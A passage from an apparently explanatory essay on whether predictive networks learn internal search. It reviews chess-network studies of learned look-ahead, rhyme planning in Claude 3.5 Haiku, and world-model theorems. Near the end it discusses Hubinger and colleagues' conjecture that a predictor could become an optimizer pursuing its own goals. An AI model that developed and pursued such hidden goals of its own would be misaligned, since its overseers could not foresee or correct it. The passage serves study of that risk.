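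Instead of searching, a network can store evaluations. It can learn from many games that a knight attacking the king and queen at once usually wins the queen, and then recognise the pattern without working out the capture. Stored evaluations can also succeed where look-ahead does badly. In a fortress, the weaker side sets up a defence that the stronger side can never break. The stronger side still has its extra pieces however many moves ahead an engine looks, so the position looks winning. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows a network finding the only move that draws by reaching a fortress, and evaluating the position correctly.

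Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of when training would favour search over stored heuristics. Let P be the total optimization done by training, measured in bits, where one bit halves the number of options that remain. There are N different situations, and training spreads its work evenly over them. The network's own search contributes x bits in each situation, and training has to spend f(x) bits to produce that search. The total for each situation is

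(P − f(x))/N + x

For example, suppose a search contributes 5 bits per situation and takes 10,000 bits to learn. If training used those 10,000 bits for stored responses instead, 1,000 situations would get 10 bits each, which is better than the search, but a million situations would get only 0.01 bits each, which is far worse. The two are equal at 2,000 situations.

In the model, every situation needs a completely different response, but in chess one pattern can help in millions of positions. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that many of their simplifying assumptions are questionable. They also expect limits on running time to favour stored heuristics, because training can do the work in advance. A base model gets only one forward pass per token, which is a very strict limit on running time.

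### Strong play without explicit search

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a network can play chess by learning an engine's evaluations. The researchers took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position, estimating the player's chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion labels and would have taken a single machine about 24 years. They then trained transformers to predict the label from the position and the move. The largest had 270 million weights and 16 layers.

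To choose a move, a program runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times, and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. By the definition above, this is a search one ply deep. But the program never examines the opponent's replies, so any information about what happens later has to come from the single pass that scores each move.

In fast games against people on Lichess, the largest network reached a rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues consider grandmaster level. Against other programs it reached only 2299. The researchers also tested it on 10,000 puzzles, each with one clearly winning line of play in which a player had to find every move.

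| Player | Puzzles solved (%) | Rating in a tournament between programs |
|---|---|---|
| Largest network, no further search | 95.4 | 2299 |
| Leela's policy network, no search | 88.6 | 2292 |
| Leela with search | 99.6 | 2858 |
| Stockfish, as used for the labels | 99.8 | 2711 |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.5 | not entered |

The network failed on 4.6% of the puzzles, compared with 0.2% for Stockfish, which it was trained to imitate. Stockfish's rating was 412 points higher, which by the usual formula means it would score about 91% against the network. Chess masters who studied the network's games found that most of its losses to programs came from a single tactical blunder in each game, of a kind that programs exploit but people may miss.

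The network also had some help from Stockfish in earning its high rating against people. When several moves all seemed certain to win, the network chose among them almost at random and sometimes failed to finish the game. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose the move when both the network and Stockfish gave all of the network's top five moves more than a 99% chance of winning.

Only 1.3% of the puzzle positions appeared in the network's training data, so it can't have memorised its answers and must have learned evaluations that apply to new positions. Some of these evaluations seem to depend on familiar kinds of position. A smaller network, with 9 million weights, was rated 2054 against programs in standard chess, but only 1539 when the pieces on the back row started in a shuffled order. A procedure that relied only on the rules of movement would work equally well from any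 starting position, although its evaluations of the resulting positions might get worse.

Adding layers didn't help much beyond a certain point. Among networks with the same number of weights, those with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5% of a set of puzzles. If networks used extra layers mainly to look further ahead, deeper ones should do better. But the 32-layer network was also narrower, so this is only weak evidence against that explanation.

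These results undermine the premise that a network must look ahead at the moment of prediction to know the consequences of moves. Stockfish had already looked ahead when it labelled the positions, and training compressed the results of that search into the network's weights. The premise holds up better in positions with complicated tactics, because the network failed most often there.

A language model has a harder task than this network, because a game record gives only the move played. Ruoss and colleagues trained one network to predict Stockfish's best move and others to predict its evaluations, using 40 million labels each. The network trained on best moves was about 250 rating points weaker. The researchers suspect that the best move alone contains too little information, since it doesn't show how good the other moves were.

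A commenter on Nardo's post thought that training on chess moves wouldn't reach human level without reinforcement learning. The networks trained on evaluations far exceeded human level without it, but their labels were much richer than a game record. GPT-3.5, which learned mostly from text, was rated 1755 against chess programs, well above a beginner's level, but it scored far lower on the puzzles than the specialised networks.

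### Future moves inside a chess network

A chess network that is strong without explicit search can still look ahead inside its forward pass. Jenner and colleagues looked for this lookahead in Leela's policy network, which is a predictor, although it reads positions rather than text. For each training position, an earlier version of Leela ran a search, and the network learned with log loss to predict what share of the search went to each move.

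"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version didn't, since these are more likely to need look-ahead. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, where Black's only legal reply is to capture it with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the rook's move to h4 before it chooses the knight's move to g6.

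The researchers mainly used a method called activation patching. They changed a detail of the position, such as the place of one piece, so that the winning move no longer worked. They then ran the network on both positions and copied its internal values for one square from the changed position into the run on the original. If the probability of the right move fell sharply, the original values for that square contained information the network needed to find that move.

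The square where the piece lands on the third ply, such as h4, was unusually important. Changing its values in a middle layer reduced the network's confidence in the right first move by up to the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 13%, which would raise the loss on that move from 1 bit to 2.9 bits. Changing ordinary squares had a much smaller effect, although the altered square and the first move's landing square also mattered.

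They also found an attention head, a part of the network that copies information between squares, that often carries information from the landing square of the third ply to that of the first. Each attention head uses a 64 × 64 table of numbers to set how much it copies from each square to each other square. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting just one of these 4,096 numbers to zero reduced the network's confidence in the right move by at least as much as a drop from 50% to 18%. Setting all the others to zero usually had a much smaller effect.

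Finally, they trained a simple formula to read the third ply from the network's internal values. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when they trained it on a copy of the network with random weights.

This is good evidence that a network trained to predict does some look-ahead. However, the puzzles were chosen because they were likely to need look-ahead, and the results were weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares several lines of play, which they regard as necessary for search.

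*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the same network's representations of the fifth and seventh plies. A formula could still read the seventh ply from these representations more accurately than from a random network's, but its accuracy was low, and Cruz thinks this is near the limit of the network's look-ahead. The network's behaviour varied a lot between types of puzzle. The attention head identified by Jenner and colleagues mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved.

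Cruz also tested 609 puzzles with alternative lines of play. Disrupting the squares in one line often led the network to choose the move that begins the other line. This is closer to search because it suggests that the network represents more than one candidate move. But the network could also do this without search, by using stored evaluations of both moves and playing the one that rates higher after the disruption.

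Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied how a newer version of Leela computes its move probabilities and found largely separate, parallel pathways for different candidate moves. In one position, White could checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move 28.8%, a pawn capture 35.8% and another queen capture 26.1%. They traced this split partly to the network giving too much weight to a defensive task of one of White's pawns.

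A search one ply deep would have found the checkmate by testing every legal move. The network therefore can't be doing a reliable tree search, even at the shallowest depth. The chess experiments support the view that it represents some future moves and more than one candidate move, and combines these with learned habits of play.

### When the right move is lost in the last layers

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. They applied the network's final step to its internal values after each layer, which shows what it would play if it stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, the winning move ranked first at a middle layer but not in the final output. In one checkmate in two moves, the final output gave the right first move a probability of only 5.8%, so a predictor with these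 probabilities would have a log loss of 4.1 bits on that move if it appeared in the game record.

They repeated the tests from Jenner and colleagues on 8,648 of these lost solutions. The network still represented the third ply, and disrupting that representation still lowered the probability of the right move. But 87% of the solutions involved giving up material, and the network mostly replaced them with quiet, safe moves.

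To test whether a preference for safety was responsible, they adjusted the network's internal values in a late layer so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%, although the network also failed some puzzles it had solved before.

The last layer also makes play much stronger in ordinary positions. Moves taken from the second-to-last layer gave a rating of 1670, and those from the last layer gave 2268. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that preferring safe moves makes sense in the games the network learned from, but that the network also prefers them in rare positions where they are wrong.

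Training would have penalized this mistake. On the lost puzzles, the search that generates Leela's training targets gave an average of 93.1% of its visits to the right move. These positions probably never occurred in training, so the network never incurred the loss they would have caused. For the argument from prediction to search, this means that even a network that contains look-ahead may predict from habit when the two disagree.

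### From chess to language

Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reported something similar to look-ahead in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a general language model. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible final words of the second line became active before it began that line. After a first line ending in "grab it", for example, these words included "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

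Training on prediction could reward this ability. If a reader expects a line of verse to end in "rabbit", words about hunger or carrots become more likely earlier in the line. A predictor that works out the probable rhymes early can lower its loss on the words leading up to them. However, Claude had further training after its base stage, so the experiment doesn't show that prediction alone produced the planning. It also doesn't show that the model compares complete lines before choosing one.

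The rhymes and the chess moves are both evidence of some look-ahead, but they don't show that the same procedure produces both. Leela's look-ahead seems to rely on parts that are specific to chess and would be no use for finding a rhyme. Jenner and colleagues found 22 attention heads that follow the knight's moves, 27 that follow the bishop's and 29 that follow the rook's. When they blocked the heads for the relevant piece from passing on information from that piece's future square, the right move became much less likely in 60% of the puzzles they tested.

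Hubinger and colleagues argue that training on varied problems might nevertheless produce general-purpose search. Chess, Go and shogi have a huge number of positions, but tree search guided by heuristics works well in all three games. A description of that strategy is much shorter than a list of good moves, and training tends to favour compact solutions. On this view, a network that has to predict chess moves, proofs and travel plans would save space by learning one procedure for all of them.

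They also explain what might prevent it. A search may give no benefit until a large part of it is in place, so gradient descent may miss it for the same reason that it probably can't learn SHA-256. A general procedure would also have to fit into one forward pass for every problem it handles. So a low loss doesn't imply that varied look-ahead amounts to general-purpose search. A network could instead have separate shortcuts for chess, rhymes and arithmetic.

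Reasoning models do search in a general way when they write out several approaches, check them and keep the best. Hubinger and colleagues expected systems that can save and reread intermediate results to be more likely to learn optimization. But reasoning models' success at chess, like their results in mathematics, is weak evidence about what a model learns to compute in a single forward pass from prediction alone.

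### Agents, world models and goals

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a result about agents that choose actions to reach a given goal in an environment they can fully observe. If such an agent comes close enough to the best possible performance on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals, it must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The theorem recovers this model from the agent's goals and actions, which is the reverse of planning, where an agent uses a model and a goal to choose actions.

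An agent's choices can reveal its model of its environment. Suppose pressing a button makes a light turn green with some probability, and an agent has to press it 100 times. Before it starts, it must bet on whether the light will turn green more than 75 times, and it bets that it will. Asked the same about 85, it bets that it won't. If the agent is good at such bets, the probability must be roughly 80%, which anyone can learn from its choices without looking inside it.

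*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) states that the error in the world model recovered from an agent that can achieve all goals of depth n is at most proportional to 1/√n. Making the goals four times as deep halves this limit on the error. The paper extends the theorem to environments that the agent can't fully observe and to agents that act partly at random. The model recovered from a partly random agent is less accurate.

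Neither result shows that a good predictor must search. Both assume an agent that succeeds at many goals, but a language model in training takes no actions and doesn't affect how the document continues. A low loss on text doesn't show that the model would succeed at many goals. The results also concern what information an agent contains, not how it chooses actions. An agent could succeed without searching by looking up the best action for every state and goal in an enormous table, and a model of the environment could still be recovered from that table.

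The chess network from Ruoss and colleagues shows that strong play towards one goal can reveal little about what a network contains. A separate program gave it the legal moves. When the researchers let it choose from all 1,968 possible move codes, its top choice was legal in only 0.5% of ordinary test positions, because it had never been trained on scores for illegal moves. A network trained to predict the best move chose a legal one 99.5% of the time.

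The claim that a predictor searches in pursuit of its own goals goes furthest beyond the evidence. In a game between two engines, an accurate predictor may have to work out what is best for White and then, on the next turn, what is best for Black. If it searches at all, it does so for each player in turn, and it doesn't have to adopt either player's goal. Leela's preference for safe moves is a goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense only if the network explicitly represents safety as an objective and searches for moves that achieve it. Sandmann and colleagues showed only that the preference affects Leela's choices.

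Hubinger and colleagues worry that, because people pursue goals, predicting them may require a process similar to human judgment, including its motives. A system that can reason about how someone else optimizes may be able to use the same machinery to optimize for itself. This is a conjecture about what training might produce, and the experiments on chess and rhymes don't test it.

### Thinking unlike a person

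At the end of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky says he expects models to think unlike people. One commenter replied that the loss a system reaches depends more on its limits and architecture than on the lowest possible loss.

Leela's policy network can miss a checkmate in one, which a person strong enough to compete with it would almost never do. This suggests that the network chooses moves in an unhuman way. But the difficulty of matching an engine's search doesn't explain the failure, because matching the search would have required finding the checkmate. A more likely explanation is that the network has to handle every position in the same 15 layers, while a person can stop and check.
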